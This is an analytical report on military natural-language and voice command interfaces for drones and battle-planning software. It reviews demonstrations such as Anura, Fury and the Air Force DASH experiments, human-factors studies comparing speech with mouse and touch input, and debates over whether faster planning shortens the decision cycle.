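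Organisers planned for the contest to last about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) announced that it was moving ahead with AVO and would publish the results once the competition ends. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators have tested entries live and looked at whether each one reduced the operator's workload and worked with different kinds of vehicle. Both are reasonable measures, but software could do well on them and still misread one order in twenty. The department's announcement, in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), doesn't include entrants, scores or an end date. It also doesn't mention voice, the part of the task that drew the most attention in January, so outsiders can't tell how far any company has got with it.

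### Voice control of small drones

Primordial Labs, an American start-up, has the longest public record of giving soldiers voice control. Its founders began developing their software, Anura, in 2021. They took early versions to several experimentation events run by Special Operations Command, according to UAS Vision's *Startup Figures the Best Way to Control Drones is Talking to Them*. In May 2023, Primordial and the manufacturer Teledyne FLIR demonstrated voice control of the Black Hornet, a tiny scout drone that U.S. soldiers already carried, at a special operations conference in Tampa. Government Executive's *US Military Now Has Voice-Controlled Bug Drones* (2023) describes the steering commands as simple.

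By early 2025 the work had moved to Army exercises. Primordial executives told Janes that soldiers from the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division would test Anura on three types of small drone over the following months. At a media event in Virginia, operators flew two models by voice to imitate how Green Berets and Rangers were using the software. This is the best public evidence that anyone in the U.S. Army commands drones by voice outside a trial, but it comes from a company event, and there are no details of the missions. Military Times (2025) reported that the firm then had contracts with four Army or other government programme offices and with five manufacturers.

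On 7 October 2026 General Dynamics Land Systems (2026), which makes the Abrams tank, announced an agreement with Primordial to put Anura inside armoured vehicles. A crew member could tell the vehicle to switch to the second radio network or turn a camera north-east, without searching through menus. The software runs on the vehicle and needs no link to a distant server. Crews are also shrinking, and the planned XM30 infantry vehicle will have a crew of two, one fewer than the Bradley it replaces.

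According to Centrum.cz's *Řekneš a tank poslechne*, neither the XM30 prototypes nor the prototype of the next Abrams carries Anura yet. The companies have kept it separate from fire control, so a crew member can't fire the gun by voice. They argue that engineers can readily verify and certify voice control of radios, sensors, displays and drones, but not of weapons. Primordial's founder says Anura only matches what the speaker wants to an available action and doesn't generate text as a chatbot does. If so, it is less able to make up missing details than an LLM that writes a plan. In an earlier public demonstration, the software rejected an order it couldn't interpret and sounded an alert.

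Primordial has had two Army research contracts, one for commanding ground robots and one for small drones launched from vehicles. The company says it has supplied thousands of licences for experiments that mix people and machines. Sky News Arabia's *الدبابات تسمع وتنفذ.. تقنية جديدة تغير ساحة القتال* reports that a strategy director at General Dynamics expects crews to carry out tasks faster with the software, but he gives no timings.

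### Fury and the Anduril headsets

Scout AI, another American start-up, gives its software far more freedom. In a demonstration in California, someone entered a command phrase into its Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed parts of it to models with around 10 billion parameters each, running on an off-road vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. According to Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, the system carried out the strike without further human intervention. Scout AI estimates that Fury needs at least another year of development before deployment.

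Fury, an agentic AI platform for battlefield drones, can take an order as short as "find the red vehicle" (New Atlas, *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*). If the vehicle isn't in sight, Fury can change its plan and send other drones to scout. But in the demonstration, the company chose and placed the only target, so the test didn't show what Fury would do with two red vehicles, or with one that had civilians beside it.

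Anduril, a defence company, is working with Meta on augmented-reality headsets that would let a soldier request a medical evacuation or direct a drone by speaking. Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude would translate the words into digital commands. Anduril has a $159 million Army contract for one version and is funding the other itself. Mass production will not start before 2028, according to РБК-Україна's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models will have to run on the headset because front lines lack the necessary network. Former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND worry that soldiers will lose concentration while listening to the radio, reading graphics and watching their surroundings.

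### Typed questions in command software

Text interfaces are more established in daily use than voice interfaces, perhaps because they avoid speech recognition and usually return information to a person. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects LLMs to a customer's data and software. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration video, an operator types questions about enemy equipment in eastern Europe, sends a drone for a closer look, and receives three options for attack, which go up the chain of command for a decision. Palantir chose the scenario and the questions, so the video shows how AIP is meant to work but isn't evidence of its reliability.

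The Maven Smart System, which Palantir also builds, puts data from many sensors on a shared map and helps staff find and choose targets. U.S. headquarters use it, and NATO bought a version for its operational command in 2025. But staff can do much of their work in Maven by clicking on the map, so its wide adoption doesn't show that officers rely on natural-language interfaces for command.

Freestone describes a mobile app that soldiers in Ukraine use to look up information, but not to give orders. Of the documented cases, it comes closest to wartime use of a language interface.

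### Russia and the United Kingdom

Russian developers presented software for controlling groups of ground and air robots at a national drone congress in October 2026. The operator speaks or types a mission into an app. The software checks whether the machines can do it, divides the mission among them, and waits for the operator to confirm by hand before starting. The operator can then follow the machines and end the mission or assign new targets if the situation changes. Миронов (2026), in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса*, credits the system to the Ushkuynik research centre, while CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* (2026) attributes it to an unnamed company based at the centre.

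The late confirmation is sensible because it lets the operator see how the software has divided the work. However, all of this comes from the developer's own description, which includes no trial with troops and no figure for how many machines one person can direct.

Britain has a better-documented trial of a different technology, the collective control of drones. The British Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, according to Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The experiments tested whether the swarm could complete typical battlefield tasks. Two industry teams supplied competing versions, one led by Applied Intuition, which also heads an American bid with OpenAI. The trials can help an army decide whether to buy swarms, but they don't show whether soldiers should command them in natural language.

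### Error rates, test conditions and combat results

Neither the companies nor the armed forces have published an error rate for any of the military systems in the table. Useful figures would distinguish between orders the software transcribed incorrectly, orders it transcribed correctly but misinterpreted, and orders it rejected. Rejected orders cause delays, while the other two errors can send a drone to the wrong place.

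A few successful demonstrations can't show that a command interface is reliable. For example, software that gets one order in 50 wrong would still carry out ten orders in a row correctly about 82 percent of the time. A test team would need roughly 150 consecutive correct orders to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 2 percent, assuming errors are independent and the test orders resemble real ones.

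The second assumption depends on test conditions, which are also missing from the public record. A buyer would need to know how noisy the tests were, how many people spoke and with what accents, whether they had practised the phrases, and how often the radio link failed. The buyer would also need to know whether the testers counted an order as a success if the operator had to repeat it. The U.S. Air Force has released timings from its DASH experiments, but those concern planning software.

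Results from combat are even scarcer. Public accounts of special forces using Anura and of Ukrainian soldiers using Palantir's app don't include how many orders users gave or questions they asked, how many of these the software got wrong, or what happened afterwards.

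## Is speaking an order faster than clicking or typing it?

For a short command, speaking is usually slower than clicking. In most controlled comparisons, people using a mouse or touchscreen finished sooner and made fewer mistakes than people using speech alone. Speech did better when one phrase replaced several menu steps or when the operator's hands were busy steering. People often did best when they could combine speech with a manual control. Almost all of these results come from simulators and desktop tests, and they measure only how long a person takes to enter a command, which is a small part of the decision cycle.

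### The case for speech

People speak faster than they type. For example, an eight-word order takes about 11 seconds to type at 45 words a minute and about 3 seconds to say at 150. Small screens slow typists down further. *Speech-based Natural Language Interface for UAV Trajectory Generation* (Meszaros, Chandarana and colleagues) cites a 2016 study by Ruan and colleagues that found speech three times as fast as typing on mobile devices. A soldier wearing gloves or riding in a shaking vehicle also has trouble clicking or tapping small on-screen targets.

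Speech also leaves the hands free for other work. In 2003, Draper and colleagues had people steer a drone by hand while entering data. Speaking the data interfered less with the steering than entering it manually, according to a summary in *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles* (Baber, Morin and colleagues, 2011). *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain* (Williamson, Draper and Calhoun, 2005) also reported a clear benefit from speech in a drone control station simulator. Draper worked on both studies, so they may not be independent evidence.

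A spoken phrase can replace a series of menu choices. In one flight demonstration, an operator controlled several drones in an urban mission by calling out predefined tasks. Skipping the menus significantly shortened the average reaction time to events.

The evidence that speech needs less training is weaker. Meszaros and colleagues let participants practise with a spoken interface and a mouse interface for up to ten minutes each, and participants took a little over two minutes on average with either one. But the mouse interface was a single drop-down list, so there was little training time for speech to reduce. A headquarters system with hundreds of functions might give a different result.

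### Phrases, lists and numbers

Australian defence researchers Mitchard and Winkles (2001) tested the claim about typing speed on the kind of data that goes into military messages. *Experimental Comparisons of Data Entry by Automatic Speech Recognition, Keyboard, and Mouse* compared speech with the usual tool for each kind of entry: a keyboard for short phrases, a mouse for picking from a list, and a keypad or on-screen number pad for figures. The main comparison counted only entries that needed no correction, which favoured speech because correcting a misheard word can take longer than saying it.

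Speech was still rarely faster. For phrases, it kept up only with people who typed more slowly than 45 words a minute. For lists, it became competitive somewhere between 15 and 20 items, when finding the right line with a mouse starts to take time. It had no advantage for numbers, which matters because military orders are full of grid references, times and frequencies. Mitchard and Winkles concluded that a keyboard and mouse interface designed around the data would outperform an equivalent speech interface, and they suggested that defence organisations focus on developing such interfaces unless operators needed their hands free.

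Their review of older work shows that the result depends heavily on what speech is compared with. In the early 1980s, Poock compared speech with typing in a simulated naval command task and found that speech was much faster and produced fewer errors. Damper and Wood later ran similar experiments but let the typists use abbreviated commands. Speech was then no faster than typing and produced significantly more errors. Poock had shown only that speech beats typing commands out in full, which doesn't establish that it beats a good keyboard interface. A company that compares its voice product with an army's clumsiest menus may be repeating the same mistake.

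### Building a flight path

In *Fly Like This* (2017), NASA researchers Chandarana, Meszaros and colleagues compared speech, hand gestures and a mouse for planning a drone's route. Their interface had a fixed vocabulary, like the one discussed earlier, and offered twelve route segments. Fourteen employees of a research centre used speech, 13 others used gestures, and everyone also used the mouse. Each person built three routes of three segments.

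The mouse was significantly faster than the other inputs. Its users also chose the correct segments most often:

| Input | Route A correct | Route B correct | Route C correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 97.6% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Speech | 95.2% | 69.0% | 92.9% |
| Gesture | 87.2% | 71.8% | 64.1% |

Speech came close to the mouse on two routes but failed badly on Route B, which included a diagonal segment whose name began with "backward". Many users said "back" or "backwards" instead, and the software's short word list contained neither. A larger vocabulary would fix this fault. Both groups saw the same list of twelve segments on screen, but speakers had to say each name in a form the software recognised instead of just clicking it.

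Speech users felt less time pressure than mouse users even though they took longer. An army that judges a voice interface by soldiers' impressions could therefore wrongly conclude that the interface saves time.

Meszaros and colleagues published a second analysis, apparently of the same 14 speech users, that was more favourable to speech. They report that speech and mouse were both 90.5 percent correct, with no statistically significant differences, and conclude that speech worked as well as the mouse. The accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with the table above. They also report that ten of the 14 made mistakes with speech and only two with the mouse. A test with so few participants can easily miss a real difference, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the two inputs are equal.

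Most users preferred the mouse. They complained about a three-second pause after each choice, which the designers had built into both interfaces, and about having no way to undo a mistake. Some spoke with exaggerated clarity because they expected the software to mishear them, but this may have made recognition less accurate because the recogniser was trained on ordinary speech.

### What operators chose

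The Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT control station let one person direct a mixed group of simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. The operator called "plays", predefined tasks such as air surveillance of a building, and the software chose a vehicle and a route. Operators could choose to call any play by mouse, touchscreen or voice.

Seven people with experience of drones or base security took part in the first experiment, and six finished it. They had 13 plays and six vehicles. After practising with mouse, speech and touch, they used the mouse far more than the other two in a 20-minute mission. Only two operators used speech, and they always confirmed each play with a mouse click. Among plays that operators completed correctly, the mouse was only 2.5 seconds faster than speech on average. No one completed a play correctly by touch, because the screen often failed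 to register a finger on the small icons.

The laboratory then enlarged the touch targets slightly, expanded the speech vocabulary from 84 words to 322, and ran longer missions with 12 vehicles. The eight new volunteers all had military experience and trained for a full day. Across 388 plays, they used speech three times and never used touch.

Reliability explains much of this preference. Clicking an icon consistently worked, while the speech recogniser got more than a fifth of the words wrong even when operators used approved phrases. The mouse menu was also well designed. Right-clicking a place on the map gave the software the location and brought up only the plays that made sense there. An operator using speech had to name both the play and the place in wording the software accepted, with a list of commands on a side monitor for reference.

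Two of the operators who used speech also forgot to confirm their plays straight away and moved on to other tasks. The spoken plays took more than 14 minutes on average to complete, though this average covers only three plays. The failure matters to designers because a spoken order is easy to forget if nothing prompts the operator to confirm it.

The same operators did choose speech when they needed information. The commander sometimes asked questions such as how long it would take to get a show of force to a particular gate, and operators got most of the information for their answers by asking the software aloud. A map has no icons for unanticipated questions. Several operators found spoken questions useful despite the poor speech recognition, which suggests that armies may get more from them than from spoken commands.

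Data on which input method operators choose are limited because people tend to stay with a tool they know. One IMPACT operator said that after starting with the mouse, it made no sense to switch. In another test, 21 enlisted soldiers controlled a ground robot using both speech and a small mouse worn on the wrist, which avoided this problem. They finished a driving course more slowly with speech, under both low and high workload, because they had to repeat commands.

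### Cameras, warnings and radio calls

Baber and colleagues studied what happens when an operator has several jobs at once. Their participants were 16 or 17 students (the paper gives both figures) with no experience of operating drones. In five-minute runs, each student managed the cameras on a simulated aircraft and a simulated ground vehicle, which both followed their routes automatically. The student had to turn the cameras to find numbered cubes, classify each number as odd or even, and acknowledge system warnings. The students used speech alone and a gamepad alone, in either order, and then any mix of the two.

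Participants responded to warnings most slowly with speech alone and fastest when they could use both speech and a gamepad. Given both, 13 of the 17 students in the paper's breakdown moved the camera with the gamepad and said "odd" or "even" aloud, without being instructed to divide the work that way. Three used only the gamepad, and one used only speech.

The students always tried the combination last, so they had more practice by then. Baber and colleagues found no sign that performance improved from run to run, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

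A week later the students returned to control one, three or five ground vehicles, using whichever input they chose. They spoke only about a tenth of their commands. As the number of vehicles rose, spoken responses to warnings became much slower, while gamepad responses slowed only a little. This weakens the idea that speech will let one person manage a swarm by talking to each vehicle in turn. The experiment didn't test giving a single instruction to the whole group, as in the Pentagon's orchestrator competition.

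Speech has a further disadvantage in a helicopter, where the crew already uses the radio. Levulis, Kim and DeLucia (2016), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input on Multiple-UAV Monitoring*, had 18 people act as air mission commander aboard a simulated Black Hawk. Each supervised two helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone, classified the drones' photographs as neutral or hostile, dealt with instrument warnings and answered radio calls. They did this for 8.5 minutes with each type of input: touch, voice, and a combination of the two.

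Participants classified more photographs, and classified them faster, with touch or with touch and voice combined than with voice alone. They also reacted to warnings sooner, answered more radio questions correctly, and reported a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation. Combining voice with touch was no worse than touch alone, but had no significant advantage over it.

*Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load on Multiple-UAV Monitoring Performance* (2018), a later article by Levulis, DeLucia and Kim on the same simulated mission, again found voice alone worse on every task. It warns designers to take care when users share communication channels. Someone telling a drone what to do can't answer the radio at the same moment, and may miss part of an incoming call.

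### Gestures and the 75-decibel limit

The most favourable result for speech comes from a comparison with a joystick. Abioye (2019) recruited 37 participants for experiments that included navigating a simulated drone (*Multimodal Speech and Visual Gesture Control Interface Technique for Small Unmanned Multirotor*, doctoral thesis, University of Southampton). Using speech and hand gestures together, they were one minute faster and 25 percent more accurate than with a standard radio-control joystick, which required 1.4 times as much mental effort. The speech and gesture interface had the advantage at higher levels of autonomy, where the drone does more of the flying itself.

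Flying with a joystick requires constant small corrections. A command that hands a manoeuvre to the software removes that work, but so would a button for the same manoeuvre. The experiment therefore supports giving drones higher-level commands, but it can't show that people should speak them instead of tapping them on a map.

Abioye also found that recognition of spoken commands worsened as noise rose, and put the practical limit for controlling a drone by voice at 75 decibels. That is roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner, and the inside of a moving tracked vehicle is far louder. The limit applies to the microphone and recogniser used in the thesis, so a noise-cancelling headset or better software could raise it. Gestures worked in light as dim as 10 lux, but Abioye did not test them above 1,400 lux, which is well below daylight, so their use outdoors is unproven.

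A soldier might avoid speaking because of noise or, on a covert patrol, because a voice can give away a position. Engineers have built a military speech recogniser that picks up whispers barely audible a metre away, intended for troops moving from house to house with both hands on their weapons.

### Matching the input to the task

Pointing works well for places because a click gives an exact location in one movement. An officer describing the same spot aloud has to read out a grid reference or use a name that the software knows. Touch and mouse are also good for choosing among a few visible options. Speech suits commands that have a short, familiar name but lie several menus deep. It also suits questions and free text from people who type slowly. An entry made up mostly of numbers is better typed on a keypad, even if it is long.

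Psychologists disagree about why combining speech with manual control helps. One theory is that people have partly separate mental resources for spatial and verbal work, so they can steer by hand and classify by voice with little interference. Another is that a single central process allocates attention to every task. Baber and colleagues lean towards a scheduling explanation, in which giving each job its own input makes it easier to switch between jobs. Either account would explain why their students kept the gamepad for the camera. The equivalent for an officer with a map would be to touch a bridge and say "watch this until 0600".

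All of these studies used recognisers from 2019 or earlier, and none used an LLM to interpret the speech. NASA and IMPACT both used versions of the Sphinx recogniser, so its weaknesses affected both sets of results. Mitchard and Winkles used software that recognised isolated words, whereas current dictation software accepts continuous speech, so their threshold of 45 words a minute is probably too low today. Current models should also accept "backwards" for "backward" and require users to repeat fewer commands.

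Better speech recognition won't make a location quicker to describe than to touch, and it won't free a radio channel. An LLM can also add delay. In the quadcopter tests described earlier, Mistral-Small3.2 took 8.2 seconds per response, more than three times the 2.5-second difference between speech and the mouse in IMPACT. An army that wants to know whether voice saves time in 2026 should test its own software against a well-designed map interface, with trained soldiers and realistic noise, and measure the time until the correct command has gone through.

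## Does a faster interface shorten the whole decision cycle?

A faster interface shortens the decision cycle only by the time it saves on one step. As an illustration, saying an eight-word order instead of typing it saves about eight seconds, or roughly 0.2 percent of an hour-long cycle. Software that drafts plans can save much more. In U.S. Air Force experiments, such software produced courses of action in less than a minute, while people took 16 to 19 minutes. But those experiments did not test voice command, and drafting courses of action is only one part of planning. A headquarters that got the full saving would still have to find the enemy, approve a plan and move its forces.

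### The 2025 DASH experiments

The Air Force's figures come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. The Air Force breaks battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight, into many decisions. For each round of DASH in 2025, several companies and a military team wrote software for one of those decisions, and serving battle managers made the same decision without the software for comparison.

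In DASH-1, in April 2025, battle managers decided how to respond to what appeared in a simulated battle, working out which actions, from attack to rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. They completed one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone, with a similar error rate. Because everyone used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement. But the seven-fold figure measures how quickly a person and the software decided together, so it is more relevant to the decision cycle than later figures that measure only how quickly the software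 produced options.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per COA. Comparing the total times instead gives a ratio of 120 (illustrative arithmetic). According to Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, had earlier put the ratio at only 16. None of these accounts explains the gap, so a buyer who hears one of these ratios should ask what it compares.

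Some of the software's plans had subtle faults and would not have worked. In an example the general gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks.

The official account is more positive. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with the general's remarks, since people also propose plans that don't work. In one case, 70 percent of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a batch of ten would contain three invalid options on average, and somebody would have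 to find them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a staff could review.

### People against software in DASH-3

In September 2025, DASH-3 required fuller plans that covered routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on both routine problems, such as planning an airstrike, and unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting.

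According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced courses of action (COAs) in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their COAs met that standard. Ohlund described the software as up to 90 percent faster. Cutting 19 minutes to one would be a reduction of almost 95 percent, so the official figures may refer to different tools or may be imprecise.

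The 97 percent figure is for one of seven tools, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the number of COAs the judges assessed. Ohlund described further limits in a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken participants beyond their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

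Participants also worked without their usual networks and performance data, which are classified. The organisers used unclassified approximations instead so that companies could take part without waiting months for security approval. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software retained everything.

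These conditions probably lowered the human score. Experienced planners working on a familiar problem with their own data would presumably do better than 48 percent. But in war, junior officers also have to deal with unfamiliar problems, so the comparison is still useful. It shows what software can do for people who are unprepared for the problem they face, but not that it plans better than experts.

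The best tool's developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The "under a minute" figure does not include the time they spent on this. A headquarters could reuse such work for many plans if its data stayed the same, but it would have to repeat some of it whenever a new weapon, unit or ally arrived.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The high score in DASH-3 therefore doesn't show that developers have fixed the kind of mistake the general described after DASH-2.

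One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's courses of action (COAs) "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The decision cycle also includes the time an officer needs to finish them. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating COAs is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out.

### The 2026 rounds

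The Air Force's next experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) in May 2026, came closer to testing a whole planning process. Developers linked software for the three decisions from 2025. One program recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry them out, and a third added the supporting forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory connected tools from different companies behind a single screen layout (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The laboratory calls its connecting software an "orchestrator", but it only passes data between programs, whereas the orchestrators in the Pentagon's drone competition command vehicles.

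Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team completed five or six taskings with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had another week of practice. It also describes how many taskings a team can complete in an hour, not how long one tasking takes from start to finish. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the experiment's data were still being analyzed but that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

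In another DASH round in July 2026, teams built software to recommend actions against targets and generate COAs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and researchers collected data on the crew's workload. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* gives no speeds or error rates, but reports that the organisers want successful tools to move to classified networks, where they would have to work with the real data missing in 2025.

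### Which tools used language models?

The public accounts of DASH and MASH don't identify which tools used LLMs. The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH-3, and it let developers choose their own methods. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, during DASH-3, but that they remained a risk, particularly with LLMs that might not recognise military jargon. His remark suggests that the Air Force at least expects to use LLMs. But conventional optimisation programs can match weapons to targets without an LLM, by searching thousands of combinations very quickly. The DASH results are therefore weak evidence about LLMs and even weaker evidence about giving orders in ordinary language.

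*COA-GPT* is a clearer test of planning through dialogue. Two researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of the units on each side. The LLM proposed a COA that ordered every friendly unit either to advance to a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The commander could then type corrections in plain English and receive a new version.

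The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A task force had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. Each side's losses and the number of friendly units that got across affected the score. Each version of the software produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Because the game plays out much the same way each time, each version's 50 runs are closer to a test of five plans than of 50.

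Even without human corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods. After corrections, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. But forces following the LLM's plans lost more units than those controlled by the expert or the earlier methods. The researchers suggest this happened because the software gave each unit one command at the start and never adjusted it, while the expert controlled units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. In a real force, subordinates exercising mission command would make many of those adjustments, so the test may understate how well the plans would work in practice.

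COA-GPT produced its first plans within seconds and could reach a final one, including the commander's changes, in a few minutes. The researchers did not time a human staff on the same job, since their expert played the battle instead of writing a plan for it. They also used the same two corrections every time. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit, and the second sent a scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups. These tests show that the LLM could act on a clear correction, but not how long a real commander would take to notice a problem and explain it.

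The enemy was also simple. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at anything in range, while its aviation unit flew the same patrol route. The researchers planned to try other terrain and an enemy with its own intentions. Military work on planning software has since moved beyond games to projects such as Thunderforge, and DASH has tested planning tools with serving officers. But until the Air Force discloses how the DASH tools work, their scores can't be treated as a follow-up to COA-GPT.

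### Where the rest of the hour goes

Suppose a decision cycle takes 60 minutes, including 19 minutes to generate COAs, as it took people in DASH-3. Software that cuts those 19 minutes to one would shorten the cycle by 30 percent, to 42 minutes. All the figures in this table are illustrative, and only the row for generating COAs uses times from an experiment.

| Step | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
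|---|---|---|
| Sensing and reporting | 12 | 12 |
| Generating COAs | 19 | 1 |
| Choosing and approving a COA | 10 | 10 |
| Writing and sending orders | 4 | 4 |
| Moving into position | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 42 |

Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share *p* of the original cycle and software makes it *s* times faster, the new cycle is (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as long as the old one. Here *p* is 19/60 and *s* is 19, which gives 0.70.

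Under this formula, the dispute over DASH's speed ratios matters little for the length of the whole cycle. The illustrative cycle would take about 44 minutes with the seven-fold improvement from DASH-1 and just over 41 with the 120-fold ratio from DASH-2. The other steps take 41 minutes, so even instant planning could not make the cycle shorter than that. Once generating COAs takes only a minute, an army would gain more by cutting two minutes from approval than by making the planning software faster.

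Sensing, approval and movement take up 62 percent of the original cycle and 88 percent of the shorter one. Planning software can do little about late or missing reports. In the fictional *Alexa, Write my OPORD* (an OPORD is an operation order), Wong imagines a headquarters that plans a campaign with an LLM. Mobile missile batteries escape because updates from forward sensors never reach the software, possibly due to jamming. The story is not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how a headquarters can plan quickly and still miss its target.

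Someone outside the planning team often has to approve the plan. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. If the planning team speeds up and the general doesn't, plans start to queue. Suppose, for illustration, that the team sends up six plans an hour and the general needs 15 minutes for each. After three hours, six plans will be waiting, and the next to arrive will wait 90 minutes. Even a plan written in one minute may be out of date by the time the general reads it.

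Checking can also use up the time saved. In the 60-minute example, the gain disappears if officers need 18 minutes longer to check ten plans from software than to check three of their own. An army that tests planning software should therefore time the whole process up to an approved order, including the time spent on plans that officers reject or repair.

The value of faster planning also depends on the operation. In a hypothetical 30-minute cycle with aircraft already overhead, cutting COA generation from 19 minutes to one shortens the cycle by 60 percent. In a hypothetical operation that takes three days to prepare and carry out, the same 18 minutes is about 0.4 percent of the total. Ships' automatic defences against incoming missiles, in use for decades, have no COA stage to speed up.

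A natural-language command interface could save time at several steps if it also helped to fill in reports and write orders. But an army would need its own timings to calculate the total saving, because the DASH results cover only some of the decisions. The Air Force's model maps more than 50 decision points in command and control, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, and Ohlund calls generating courses of action one small portion of the whole.

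### The argument over tempo

A shorter cycle is valuable only if acting sooner helps. Those who think it does usually start from John Boyd's OODA loop, in which the side that completes the loop first changes the situation while its opponent is still deciding. The opponent's plan is then out of date, so it must observe and decide again, and may fall further behind each time. In a hypothetical case, if an enemy needs 60 minutes to find and strike a headquarters that moves every 42 minutes, each strike will hit empty ground.

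On this view, a small time saving can have a large effect if it lets a force strike before the target moves. A force with a 60-minute cycle would miss a missile launcher that stays in one place for 50 minutes, but a force with a 42-minute cycle could hit it. If the launcher moves after half an hour or stays all day, saving those 18 minutes makes no difference. The case for speed is therefore strongest against mobile targets and weakest against fixed ones such as bridges and bunkers.

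Wong reports that some American defence analysts want rapid adoption because they expect China's armed forces to put military advantage ahead of ethical concerns. If they are right, a careful army could end up always reacting to a less careful one. Henley likewise opens an account of MASH by asserting that U.S. forces must decide faster than any adversary.

Wong quotes Adam Aycock, a retired U.S. Navy captain, and William Glenney of the Naval War College, who object that a commander may not learn the effect of one move until several more have been made, and that a competent enemy will try to hide or falsify the evidence. When feedback is this slow, faster planning leads to more decisions based on the same old information. In a hypothetical case where it takes two hours to find out whether a strike worked, a commander with a 60-minute cycle makes two decisions without knowing the result, and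 one with a 42-minute cycle makes nearly three.

Boyd's supporters can answer that the loop begins with observation, so a force that acts without new information hasn't completed it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an army that buys faster planning software without improving its sensors and reporting. Much of the disagreement is about whether observation can keep pace with planning. The published DASH results measure how quickly and how well people and software answered set problems. They don't address whether observation can keep up, or which side would have won if the opponent had adapted.

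Critics also worry that the race for speed will put unreliable software into service. Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim of Georgetown University, whom Wong also quotes, warn that a model can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. They hope that commanders' need for trustworthy systems will discourage a rush to deploy untested ones, but note that countries may tolerate different levels of risk. One country's haste could then push its rivals to shorten their own testing.

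The danger is greatest in a crisis that could still end without a war. If a warship fires on an aircraft by mistake, an hour's delay gives the other government time to telephone and find out what happened. If both sides can plan and launch a reply within minutes, an accident can become an exchange of strikes before anyone has explained it. In Wong's fictional story, the software's first three plans go beyond the headquarters' authority or extend attacks into the enemy's mainland, and the officers spend several hours refining their instructions to get acceptable ones. The story illustrates how a delay that looks wasteful may give someone time to notice a dangerous plan.

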